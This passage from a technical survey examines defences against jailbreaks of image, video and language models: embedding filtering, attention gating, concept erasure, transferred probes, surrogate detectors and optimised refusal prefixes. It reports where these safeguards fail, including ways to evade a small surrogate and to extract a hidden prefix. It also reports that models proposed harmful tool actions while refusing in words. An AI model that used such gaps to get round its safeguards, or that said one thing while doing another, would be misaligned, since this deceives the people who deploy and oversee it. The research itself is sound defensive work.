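Many defences for image and video models change a component that only some model families have, so they may be unusable on a given model even when a developer can read and change its weights. A deployer of a closed system lacks that access and also cannot tell which defences would fit the undisclosed architecture.

### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

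Most of the image and video models in this research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. A separate network, the text encoder, first converts the prompt into embeddings, one for each token. The main network, the denoiser, then works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture or video. At each step it estimates the noise in the latent twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference:

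ε = ε_empty + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

The constant w sets how closely the result follows the prompt. If the two noise estimates for one number in the latent are 0.2 and 0.3 and w is 7, the software uses 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. The software then removes part of this estimated noise and repeats the process. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into a picture or a series of frames.

In many models the prompt influences the denoiser through cross-attention. Each position in the latent produces a query vector, and each prompt token produces a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d numbers per key, the layer computes

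A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

and passes on A · V. Each row of A holds weights that add up to 1 and determine how much each token affects one position. If the prompt mentions a wristwatch, the positions that will become the watch put much of their weight on that word.

Researchers developed many of these defences on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that has separate cross-attention layers inside a type of network called a U-Net. Newer models often use a transformer instead. Some, such as Flux, have separate weights for text and image tokens. Others, such as Z-Image, put both kinds of token into a single sequence and process them with the same weights.

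### SAFREE, step by step

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works inside a diffusion model without retraining it. The developer lists words and phrases for a concept to suppress, such as nudity, and runs them through the model's text encoder. The resulting vectors are the columns of a matrix C, and all combinations of these columns make up the toxic-concept subspace.

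SAFREE then looks for trigger tokens, the parts of a prompt that pull it towards this subspace. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far the average lies from the subspace:

d_i = ‖(I − P) · m_i‖, with P = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

Here m_i is the average without token i, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. If removing a token moves the average away from the subspace, that token was bringing the prompt closer to it. SAFREE flags token i if d_i is more than 1% above the mean of the other distances.

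Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the toxic concept is the direction (1, 0), so an embedding's distance from the concept is the size of its second number. A prompt has three tokens with embeddings (0, 1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.3). The average is (0.55, 0.55) without the first token, (0.45, 0.65) without the second and (0.1, 0.9) without the third, so the distances are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90. SAFREE flags only the third token, because its distance of 0.90 is well above 0.60, the mean of the other two distances.

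The next step replaces the embedding e of a flagged token with

e′ = P_input · (I − P) · e

Multiplying by (I − P) removes the toxic part, which turns (0.9, 0.3) into (0, 0.3). P_input then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages m_i, so that it still fits the rest of the prompt. In the example that space is the whole plane, so this step changes nothing. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the flagged token with a blank embedding, which made the images slightly worse. To find and replace trigger tokens, SAFREE must read the text encoder's output and overwrite part of it before it reaches the denoiser.

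SAFREE then decides for how many denoising steps to use the changed embeddings:

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′))

where p is the original prompt embedding and p′ its projected version. If the projection barely changes the prompt, the cosine is close to 1 and t′ is about 5. If the two are at right angles, t′ is about 7.3. SAFREE rounds t′, uses the filtered embeddings for that many steps and returns to the original ones for the rest, so it needs control over the denoising loop.

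SAFREE's last step changes features of the latent inside the denoiser. It applies a Fourier transform to the features for both the original and the filtered prompt, separating coarse patterns (low frequencies) from fine detail. Wherever a low-frequency value is larger under the filtered prompt, SAFREE multiplies that value by a constant below 1, then reverses the transform. Yoon and colleagues added this step because unsafe content usually appears in particular regions of an image.

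They call the method "architecture agnostic" and tested it on both U-Nets and transformers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, attack success rates on four sets of adversarial prompts fell from 70–99% to 11–59%. On CogVideoX-5B, an open-weight video model, they used 296 harmful prompts in five categories and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the videos. Averaged over the categories, the share judged unsafe fell from 79.6% to 51.6%. For sexual content it fell from 75.8% to 30.3%, but for racist content only from 73.3% to 64.4%.

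These results support only the claim that SAFREE can work on various models that have a text encoder, a denoising loop and latent features the developer can change. An image model that generates its output token by token has no denoising steps to filter.

### Changing the noise estimate or the attention

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, find and project trigger tokens in much the same way, but add a third noise estimate, which the denoiser makes for the unwanted concept:

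ε = ε_empty + w · [(ε_prompt − ε_empty) − μ · (ε_concept − ε_empty)]

The last term pushes the video away from the concept. Its strength μ grows during generation, because early changes would disturb the overall composition. μ also depends on an average over all frames, which keeps the video smooth. On AnimateDiff, another open-weight video model, VideoEraser reduced the average toxicity score from 72.9% to 37.9%, compared with 48.9% for SAFREE. VideoEraser also runs on several other U-Net models and on CogVideoX, but like SAFREE it needs access to the prompt embeddings and control of every denoising step.

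Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCA*, act on cross-attention. They found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce increasingly different attention patterns as denoising proceeds, especially in the deeper layers. To set up the defence, they run harmless prompts through the model and record the mean and variance of the attention features in 16 layers over the first 60 steps. For a new prompt, SafeCA measures how unusual each feature a is:

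z = (a − mean) / standard deviation

and multiplies the matching keys and values by

gate = exp(−0.7 · max(0, z − τ))

The threshold τ comes from the harmless prompts. If z is below τ, the gate is 1 and nothing changes. If z is 2 above τ, the gate is about 0.25, so the token has much less influence on the video. Two other corrections keep the attention close to its usual range and reduce patterns that don't resemble those of harmless prompts. The gate alone reduced attack success from 54.3% to 34.7%, and all three parts reduced it to 23.9%.

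SafeCA does not change the weights, but it has to read and overwrite keys and values during generation. Its statistics are also specific to one model's layers, so a developer would have to collect them again for another model. Liang and colleagues suggest using the signal with closed models by identifying the risky words in a prompt, rewriting the prompt and sending the new version to the commercial service. They illustrate this with one prompt for OpenAI's video model Sora.

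### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure, a form of unlearning, tries to remove a model's ability to depict something. ESD, an early method, fine-tunes the denoiser so that its noise estimate for the unwanted concept moves towards

target = ε_empty − η · (ε_concept − ε_empty)

which points away from the concept, with η setting how far. UCE, another method, uses a formula to edit the matrices that process the text, and takes a few seconds. Both originally targeted the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion.

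Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, tried to apply erasure methods to Z-Image Turbo, an open-weight model. When they fine-tuned it directly, it produced noise instead of pictures, whichever layers they chose. The cause was the architecture. Stable Diffusion has separate matrices for the text in its cross-attention layers, and a developer can edit those without touching the ones that process the image. In Z-Image, the same matrix W processes both:

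image: H_image · W  text: H_text · W

A change to W that weakens a word therefore also disturbs the picture. Jiang and colleagues solved this by adding a correction ΔW for text tokens only:

image: H_image · W  text: H_text · (W + ΔW)

With this change the older methods worked again, to varying degrees. In images generated from 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector found 649 instances with the original model, 362 with one version of ESD, 157 with UCE and 161 with Z-Erase, which also limits changes to unrelated images. But UCE raised the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 26.3 to 38.4, while Z-Erase raised it only to 26.5.

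Jiang and colleagues also tried a shortcut that leaves the weights unchanged and sets the attention to the offending word to zero. It erased the concept when the prompt named it plainly, but on one set of adversarial prompts 82.8% of attempts still succeeded, compared with 24.9% against Z-Erase.

According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), developers cannot directly transfer the erasure methods ESD, UCE and MACE to Flux or the video model Open-Sora, because neither model has separate cross-attention layers. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) treats ESD as incompatible with Flux because ESD works on predicted noise, whereas Flux predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move. But UCE could run on Flux after switching its target from the attention blocks to the embedding layers.

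Z-Erase overcame even ESD's incompatibility by using the same idea with velocities in place of noise estimates. Architecture dependence therefore often defeats a particular implementation. Researchers with the weights can rebuild the defence for the new design, but only the provider can do this for a closed model.

Defences for video models must also determine where and when to intervene. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) describes CLEAR, a method that learns which depth of the network to change, and reports tests on two open-weight video models. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanVideo* that an unwanted concept can emerge gradually and vary between frames, so a fixed intervention may miss it. Their method adapts to this variation, and it resisted attempts to recover the concept better than earlier methods did when the protected pipeline remained intact. A provider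 can keep the pipeline intact on its own servers, but not after distributing the weights.

### Nine defences on two open-weight models

*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences before proposing its own external filter. Its lead author, Siyuan Liang, was also the lead author of *SafeCA*. The jailbreak test used 280 prompts from the T2VSafetyBench benchmark, 20 from each of 14 risk categories, on CogVideoX and Open-Sora. The table combines the paper's assessment of each defence with the attack success rates (ASR) it reported.

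| Defence | Acts on | Needs model access | Needs training | Suits closed systems | ASR, CogVideoX | ASR, Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| Keyword filter | Prompt | No | No | Yes | 44.1% | 42.1% |
| Toxicity classifier | Prompt | No | No | Yes | 54.5% | 52.9% |
| Splitting up sensitive words | Prompt | No | No | Yes | 47.3% | 52.1% |
| Adversarial training | Weights | Yes | Yes | No | 0.0% | 34.3% |
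| Unlearning | Weights | Yes | Yes | No | 0.1% | 45.2% |
| SAFREE | Embeddings and latent | Yes | No | No | 55.3% | No result |
| Frame classifier | Video | No | Yes | Yes | 54.9% | 43.8% |
| Classifier on a description of the video | Video | No | Yes | Yes | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Review by GPT-4o | Video | No | No | Yes | 47.2% | 41.9% |

The three defences that need access to the model are also the three that Liang and colleagues consider unsuitable for closed systems. Two of them were by far the most effective on CogVideoX. In this version of adversarial training, the model learns to answer harmful prompts with a warning video. The unlearning method trains it to minimise

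L(ordinary videos) − L(harmful videos)

where L measures the model's error, so that it gets better at ordinary videos and worse at harmful ones.

On Open-Sora, with the same access, both methods were much less effective. The gap also appeared on 50 harmful descriptions from another dataset, SafeWatch. After adversarial training, attacks on these succeeded 5.0% of the time on CogVideoX and 38.8% on Open-Sora. Full write access to a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a training method will protect it.

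The result on CogVideoX is also less impressive than 0.0% suggests, because the training damaged the model. Liang and colleagues measured video quality with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video counterpart of the image measure above. A network trained on real videos turns each video into a list of features, and the measure compares the features of generated and real videos:

FVD = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + Tr(S_real + S_gen − 2(S_real · S_gen)^½)

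Here m is the average of the features, S is their covariance matrix (how they vary together), and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The distance is 0 if the averages and covariances match, and a larger distance means the generated videos look less like real ones.

For harmless prompts on CogVideoX, adversarial training raised the distance from 474.6 to 1268.0, and unlearning raised it to 1469.5. With adversarial training, a score for how well the videos matched their prompts fell from 0.299 to 0.145. A model that has largely stopped following prompts will also fail to follow harmful ones, so part of the protection probably came from this loss of ability. On Open-Sora, adversarial training raised the distance only from 639.1 to 747.1, but it protected the model less.

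The training data may also have made the test easier. It included 280 prompts drawn at random from T2VSafetyBench, which also supplied the 280 test prompts, and the paper's main text doesn't rule out an overlap between the two sets.

### Why results for SAFREE disagree

The difference between 55.6% and 55.3% on CogVideoX amounts to about one prompt in 280, which suggests that SAFREE had no effect. Other tests found a clear one:

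| Source | Model | Without defence | With SAFREE | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | CogVideoX-5B | 79.6% | 51.6% | 35% |
| Xu and colleagues | AnimateDiff | 72.9% | 48.9% | 33% |
| Liang and colleagues, *T2VShield* | CogVideoX | 55.6% | 55.3% | 1% |
| Liang and colleagues, *SafeCA* | CogVideo | 62.1% | 36.5% | 41% |
| Liang and colleagues, *SafeCA* | Open-Sora | 52.3% | 38.2% | 27% |

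Differences between the prompts explain some of this. The tests by Yoon and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used five categories of harm, such as violence and pornography, that a developer can describe in a short list of words. T2VSafetyBench also covers copyright, political content and "temporal risk", where the harm comes from a sequence of frames. SAFREE can only suppress concepts on its list, and these additional categories are harder to list.

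But the two papers led by Liang both used 280 prompts from T2VSafetyBench and still reached opposite results. They sampled the prompts separately and may have used different versions of the video models. The quality scores suggest that SAFREE's settings also differed. In *T2VShield*, the videos for harmless prompts had the same FVD with SAFREE as without it, 474.6. In *SafeCA*, SAFREE changed such videos heavily, and their structural similarity to the undefended versions was only 0.19, where 1 means identical. In the *T2VShield* test, SAFREE may hardly have intervened, so its 55.3% is weak evidence that the method fails on CogVideoX.

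The Open-Sora result in the table also contradicts *T2VShield*, which gives no SAFREE result for that model and says the defence is difficult to apply because Open-Sora offers limited access to its intermediate representations. Open-Sora's weights are public, and the later paper reports a 27% reduction. SafeCA depends on cross-attention, which Open-Sora lacks according to *EraseAnything++*, so these papers may have used versions of Open-Sora with different architectures. If so, a developer cannot tell from a model's name alone whether a defence will fit.

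### How much internal access adds

In *SafeCA*'s main comparison, 54.29% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 45.36% with a keyword filter, 43.25% with VideoEraser, 39.64% with SAFREE, 29.73% with T2VShield and 23.93% with SafeCA. T2VShield uses only prompts and finished videos, but it stopped more attacks than VideoEraser and SAFREE, which work inside the model. It lowered the success rate by 24.6 percentage points, about four-fifths of SafeCA's 30.4-point reduction.

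SafeCA and T2VShield differ by about 16 prompts out of 280. If the two methods were equally good and the results were independent samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. SafeCA also did better by 6 to 7 points in the separate tests on Open-Sora and CogVideo, and by 1.6 points on SafeWatch, so its advantage is probably real in this set-up.

However, Liang and colleagues were comparing their new method, SafeCA, with their older external filter, T2VShield, which did worse in this test than in its own paper. On Open-Sora, T2VShield allowed 17.2% of attacks in the 2025 test and 29.5% in the 2026 test, although the rates without a defence were almost the same. T2VShield's 2025 rate is lower than the 23.4% reported for SafeCA in 2026. The comparison also leaves out *TrajShield* (2026), a newer defence with reported results on the closed models Veo and Sora.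 The evidence therefore suggests that internal access gives at most a modest advantage in blocking attacks on video models, and a better external filter might remove that advantage.

SafeCA has a clearer advantage in speed. It adds about 0.1 seconds per video, compared with 17.1 seconds for T2VShield, because it adjusts a computation that the model is already performing, while T2VShield has to run other models on the prompt and the video. The exact ratio is uncertain because Liang and colleagues may have reused the T2VShield time from the 2025 paper, which is almost identical even though it was measured on a much faster graphics card. Results on harmless videos were mixed. SafeCA's videos were less structurally similar to the undefended versions than T2VShield's (0.34 compared with 0.38), but slightly smoother from frame to frame.

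## Whether a defence can be carried over from another model

Open-weight models give a deployer all the access that closed models do not. A deployer could therefore try to build a defence on an open model and use it to protect a closed one. If this worked, the argument's third premise, that nothing from another model makes up for the missing access, would be false.

Researchers use "transfer" for several different procedures. A developer can move a probe or a steering vector from one model into another, run a detector on an open model that reads the same prompts as the closed one, or use open models to design text and then send it to the closed one. These procedures require very different levels of access to the closed model.

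### Why a copied probe fails

Each model develops its own internal coordinates during training. Suppose that activations contain only two numbers, and that model A stores harmfulness along the direction (1, 0) and model B along (0, 1). A probe for A has the weights w = (1, 0). On a harmful prompt, A's activation is (2, 0) and the probe reads 2. On the same prompt B's activation is (0, 2), and the copied probe computes

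w · h = 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0

which is what it would read for a prompt with no harmful content. A copied steering vector has the same problem, because adding (1, 0) in B changes whatever B happens to store along that axis.

Rotating the weights by 90 degrees makes the probe work on B. The rotation turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so the weights (1, 0) become (0, 1) and the reading on B's harmful activation becomes 2. To find the rotation, the developer needs activations from both models for the same prompt. For example, a harmless prompt that gives (3, 1) in A and (−1, 3) in B is enough to determine it. Without B's activations, every rotation is equally plausible. If the developer guessed (0, −1) for the weights, the reading would be −2 and the filter would rate the most harmful prompts as the safest.

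An alignment map is a learned function that does the job of this rotation for real models. Two models' activations can differ in length as well as orientation, so the map is usually a rectangular matrix that also stretches and mixes the numbers. This creates a difference between probes and steering vectors, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take into account. Suppose that B's activation is (x + y, y) whenever A's is (x, y), and that A stores the feature as y. Adding 1 to y in A corresponds to adding (1, 1) in B. But a probe for y in B should have the weights (0, 1), because B's second number is y. In general, if M maps A's activations to B's and N maps B's to A's,

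steering vector: v_B = M · v_A

probe: w_B = Nᵀ · w_A

Developers have to fit both M and N on activations from both models.

Copying without a map can work between close relatives. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tried it on the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family in which these two sizes have activations of equal length. Their method computes a steering vector from harmful and harmless prompts, scales it to length 1 to get s, and builds it permanently into the weights:

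W′ = W + α · s · mᵀ

Here W is any matrix whose output the model adds to its activations, m is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the change. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, attacks on the 14B model succeeded 81.2% of the time without the change, 43.9% with the model's own direction and 34.5% with the direction copied from the 32B model. The reduction was smaller for the 32B model, where attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time without the change, 72.6% with its own direction and 76.9% with the direction copied from the 14B model.

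These two models apparently share some of their coordinates. Abu Shairah and colleagues leave open why, and they did not test a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect any change of this size would produce. Even if sibling models often share coordinates, this would not help a deployer of a closed model, because the method requires changing the weights.

### Moving a safety direction into an image model

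In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred a safety direction from language models to image and video models to avoid collecting harmful examples for each new generator.

They started with 1,000 pairs of prompts covering six categories of harm. The two prompts in a pair describe almost the same scene, for example a man lying still on a pavement at night and a bloodied corpse in the same place. A source model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen3.5 9B) reads both prompts, and the software averages the last layer's activations over all tokens. If h(x) is this average for prompt x, the direction is

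v_source = average over pairs of [h(safe prompt) − h(unsafe prompt)]

It points from unsafe towards safe, so adding it should make the described scene less harmful. Triggering a refusal would not help, since an image model has to produce an image.

The next step connects the source model to the target's text encoder. Poppi and colleagues ran 27,000 harmless texts, taken from Wikipedia and image captions, through both networks and subtracted each network's average activation. They then compared three kinds of map. Ridge regression looks for the matrix W that minimises

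‖W · H_source − H_target‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each column of H is the activation for one text, and λ penalises large weights. An orthogonal map is closer to the rotation in the two-number example, because it preserves lengths and angles as far as the different sizes allow. They compute it by decomposing H_target · H_sourceᵀ into U · Σ · Vᵀ and setting W = U · Vᵀ. The last option was a small neural network, which can also represent curved relationships.

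A map fitted only on harmless texts may stretch or shrink the safety direction arbitrarily. Poppi and colleagues therefore keep the orientation that the map gives and set the length separately:

β = median length of target activations / median length of source activations

v_target = β · ‖v_source‖ · W v_source / ‖W v_source‖

If the median lengths are 10 in the source and 30 in the target, β is 3, so a source direction of length 2 is scaled to length 6. In a test on the image model Flux1-Schnell, steering was weaker and less stable without this correction.

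Finally, the software adds α · v_target to the embedding of every token before the image generator uses it. The main results use α = 5, except for Z-Image-Turbo, which is more sensitive and uses α = 3. The table shows what each step requires.

| Step | Access to the source model | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the direction from 1,000 pairs | Read | None |
| Run the harmless texts and fit the map | Read | Read |
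| Set the length | Uses the recorded activations | Uses the recorded activations |
| Choose the strength α | None | Write, and inspection of the images |
| Steer | None | Write, for every prompt |

With this method, the developer does not need harmful data for the target model, but still needs read and write access to the model.

The method works well with that access. Poppi and colleagues generated images from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content, and counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. The table gives the share of unsafe images, with the Fréchet Inception Distance in brackets (higher means worse image quality). The carried directions come from Llama 3.1 8B, and the target's "own direction" comes from running the harmful pairs through the target.

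| Target | No steering | Own direction | Random direction | Carried, ridge map | Carried, orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% (29.2) | 8.5% (35.3) | 28.1% (31.8) | 11.0% (35.5) | 3.8% (34.4) |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% (34.5) | 9.6% (43.5) | 29.9% (36.6) | 12.4% (42.4) | 3.5% (49.1) |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% (31.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 22.2% (42.1) | 17.1% (33.9) | 8.7% (43.1) |
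| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% (31.7) | 9.1% (42.1) | 17.1% (45.8) | 10.5% (42.2) | 0.2% (73.5) |

With the ridge map, the carried direction came within 3 percentage points of the target's own direction on every model, at almost the same image quality, so little seems to be lost in the transfer. The orthogonal map let through fewer unsafe images but usually reduced image quality more. On Z-Image-Turbo the distance more than doubled, so the 0.2% unsafe rate partly reflects images that had lost much of their content.

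The random directions, which serve as a control, had little effect on the two Flux models but removed over 40% of the unsafe images on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, so part of the improvement on those two comes from disturbing the text encoder in any direction. The ridge map also worked on 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an adversarial collection. It reduced unsafe images on Flux1-Dev from 21.1% to 4.5%, compared with 2.7% for the model's own direction.

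Poppi and colleagues report that the share of unsafe videos from the open-weight model Wan2.2 fell from about 75% to about 7%. But the 75% was measured at α = −3, which pushes the model towards unsafe content, so the drop overstates the benefit over an unmodified model.

All the targets were open-weight models whose text encoders are themselves published language models. If a closed image service were known to use a public text encoder, a deployer might get around the need for read access by downloading that encoder and fitting the map locally. The deployer still couldn't add the resulting direction to the service's model, because the API accepts only text.

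### How well alignment maps work between text models

Maps between text models have to connect middle layers of the two networks, and their results are less consistent. The simplest case is two models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions at once, using an objective that favoured maps that undo each other. They tested a map by "stitching" the models together. The smaller model processed a text up to a middle layer, the map translated its activations, and the larger model completed the processing. The larger model's prediction error rose by 11% for a pair of GPT-2 models and by 39% for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

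Probes transferred well. A probe trained on the activations of a 70-million-parameter model was about as accurate on the translated activations of a 160-million-parameter model from the same family as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering transferred less reliably. Chen and colleagues used transferred vectors to make Gemma 2 answer in another language, and these worked nearly as well as the model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others.

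Developers must also decide which layers to connect, especially when the models differ in depth. Many methods match layers by relative depth, so that a layer halfway through one model corresponds to the halfway layer of the other. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let a small network learn the correspondence from about 1,000 conversations. It rebuilds each target layer as a weighted mix of source layers,

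mixed layer i = Σ_j a_ij · (source layer j)

and then translates the mix into the target's coordinates. The weights a_ij depend on the prompt.

Across 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the learned maps used several neighbouring source layers to predict each target layer, and they did much worse when restricted to one. The real activation closest to the prediction was the correct one for 81% to 85% of test prompts, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 69% to 76% when layers were matched by relative depth. The advantage was greatest between models from different families, although pairs that included Gemma gave weaker results.

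A good overall match between two models' layers did not guarantee a good detector. Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes that detect whether a model is about to give a false answer, and these reached an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores may be low partly because false answers are hard to detect with any probe. Relative-depth matching produced much worse layer maps but scored nearly as well, at 0.65 to 0.66.

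Sadeghi and Becker got better results when they moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared each carried probe with the target's own by the share of above-chance performance it kept:

(AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5)

If the target's own probe scores 0.97 and the carried one 0.90, subtracting 0.50 from each gives a share of 0.40 / 0.47, or 85%. Across the twelve combinations of model pair and concept, this share ranged from 81% to 91%. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the matching probe in eleven of the twelve combinations. Nine combinations were inconclusive under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand, so they describe this difference between vectors and probes as a tendency.

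They also found that the maps, which they had fitted on neutral text, explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on that kind of text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. This matters for security because a jailbreak can look much less like ordinary text than a restaurant review does, so a map fitted on harmless prompts might describe it poorly. However, neither of the two concepts was harmfulness, and the good results of Poppi and colleagues on adversarial image prompts are a reason not to be pessimistic in general about carrying defences over.

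In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested harmful behaviour directly, using models that could propose actions through software tools, such as filtering job applicants. The models sometimes proposed a harmful action while refusing it in words. Bonás and colleagues estimated a direction associated with such actions in a small model, transferred it to a larger model from the same family through a map fitted on harmless inputs, and subtracted it there. Harmful actions fell by 35.15 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 7.65 points in Ministral 3 14B. They did not select a subtraction strength for Qwen3.5 27B because its development tests contained no suitable actions to reduce. Subtracting random directions changed the rates by at most 1.63 points, so an arbitrary change of the same size probably would not have produced these reductions.

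The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on which AI model classified the actions as harmful or not. When two of these models re-examined 952 cases for the Llama model, they gave different labels in 59% of them. The reduction for Llama ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on the classifying model. The directions carried over to the larger model had no consistent advantage over directions estimated in that model itself.

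Bonás and colleagues needed the larger model's activations to fit the map, and they needed to observe how the model behaved under steering to choose the steering strength. They list this need for access as a limitation. Sudakov and colleagues restrict their method to open models and to closed models whose own providers run it.

Learning a map between models may not always require matched prompts. Poppi and colleagues cite work by Jha and colleagues that translated text embeddings between models without paired data. If this extended to activations, a deployer would no longer need both models' activations for the same prompts, but would still need a collection of vectors from the closed model, which the API does not return. A probe also needs a new activation for every prompt it checks, so it would have no input even if a perfect map were obtained elsewhere.

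### Running the detector on another model

A deployer can avoid maps by leaving the detector on the open model and running that model on its own machines as a surrogate. The surrogate receives a copy of each incoming prompt. A probe reads the surrogate's activations, or a gradient method such as GradSafe analyses its gradients, and the software forwards the prompt to the closed model only if the resulting score is low.

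A probe inside the protected model computes f(h_protected(x)) for a prompt x. The surrogate arrangement computes f(h_surrogate(x)), which depends only on the prompt, not on the protected model. The surrogate and its probe are therefore an external filter, like a guard model, which is a separate model trained to classify prompts. This is why the arrangement works through an API. Its white-box method needs access only to the internals of the surrogate, which the deployer owns.

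A detector that runs on a surrogate model does not show the deployer how the protected model itself would react to a prompt. Suppose a closed model would comply with 20 out of 100 jailbreak prompts and the surrogate detector catches 90 of the 100. If the closed model would refuse all ten missed prompts anyway, the attack success rate falls from 20% to 0%. If it would comply with all ten, the rate falls only to 10%. The deployer cannot tell from the detector's score on the surrogate which outcome is closer to the truth, and so has to test the two systems together.

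The worse outcome is plausible when the closed model is much more capable. A small surrogate may fail to decode a request in a rare language or an unusual encoding that the larger model handles easily, and the surrogate's activations would show little sign that the request is harmful. A probe inside the larger model would at least have access to the relevant information. The surrogate may also lack context, since the closed model can generate hidden reasoning that the deployer never receives in full.

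Some existing results show that this kind of filter can be useful. Xie and colleagues compared GradSafe, running on Llama 2, with GPT-4. They scored GradSafe against labels that described the prompts, regardless of how Llama 2 would have answered. GradSafe in effect worked as a prompt filter, and it was about as accurate as GPT-4's own verdicts. However, they did not place GradSafe in front of GPT-4 and count the jailbreaks that still succeeded. The alignment-map experiments do not provide that number either, because all their targets were open-weight models.

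The choice of surrogate also matters, because GradSafe works poorly on a model without safety training. The closed model's training does not affect the detector's score, so the detector works the same way after the provider replaces that model. The deployer should still check whether the new model is vulnerable to different prompts.

The same approach can work for images and video. The prompt rewriting that Liang and colleagues suggest in *SafeCA* can be done this way, because an open video model can supply the attention patterns and the closed service receives only the rewritten text. Their single example does not show how often the rewriting succeeds.

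A surrogate model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, and it adds a delay because each prompt has to pass through it before the closed model starts. A deployer who can accept this should compare the surrogate with an ordinary guard model of the same size, because both do the same job and have the same access to the closed model.

### Optimising a protective text on open models

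Every API accepts text, so a defence in the form of text can be applied to a closed model without access to its weights or architecture. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses open models to search for a short prefix that makes a model refuse jailbreaks. The deployer's software places the prefix before every user message, and the user does not see it.

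The search adapts adversarial training, but it changes the words of a prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. It alternates between improving a simulated attack and improving the prefix. For the prefix d, the objective is

minimise over d: α · L(useful answer | d + harmless question) + (1 − α) · L(refusal | d + attacked harmful request)

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the stated reply. The first term keeps the model helpful and the second makes it refuse attacks. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that one prefix gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 but a useful answer only 0.2. Its loss is 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.5 × 0.11, or 0.86. A prefix with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.46, so the search prefers it, even though it refuses attacks slightly less often.

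The prefix in the experiments was 15 tokens long. Trying every combination would be impossible, so Mo and colleagues used gradients to find promising replacements for each token, tested a random sample of them and kept the one with the lowest loss. They repeated this for 100 rounds, using 25 harmful requests and a pool of 100 harmless questions. The search needs a model's gradients, but the resulting prefix is ordinary text.

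Mo and colleagues first optimised a separate prefix for each of two open models and tested it on that model. The average success rate across five kinds of attack fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.3 points on both models. With SafeDecoding, which needs access to token probabilities at every step, the attack success rates were 4.2% and 0.8% in the same tests, so the prefix was at least as effective without needing any such access at run time.

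These figures are for prefixes tailored to the model they protect. For a closed model, Mo and colleagues optimise the prefix on one or more open models and then attach it to the closed one. To help the prefix work across models, they add up the losses and gradients of several open models that share a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. They report low attack success rates for prefixes moved between open models, and good transfer to closed models.

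This is evidence that premise 3 does not always hold, since white-box work on one model helped protect another that the defender could not inspect. But the closed models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and a prefix might work less well on a current one. The search raises the probability that a refusal directly follows the prompt, whereas many newer models generate reasoning before they answer. A closed model may also split the prefix into different tokens from those the search selected.

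Mo and colleagues' comparison shows how strongly the effect of a fixed text can depend on the model. A hand-written defence called Self-reminder left all five attack success rates unchanged on Vicuna-7B but reduced the average from 32.6% to 1.4% on Llama-2-7B. The effect of an optimised prefix may vary less between models, but a deployer cannot know how well it works on a particular closed model without testing it.

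The tests also assumed that attackers did not know the details of the defence. Mo and colleagues consider resistance to fully informed attackers an ideal rather than a practical goal. In a public product, someone might get the model to repeat its hidden prefix and then design an attack around it. A prefix also works only if the model keeps following it during the attack, whereas a filter can block a request regardless of what the model would do.

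### What a deployer can use

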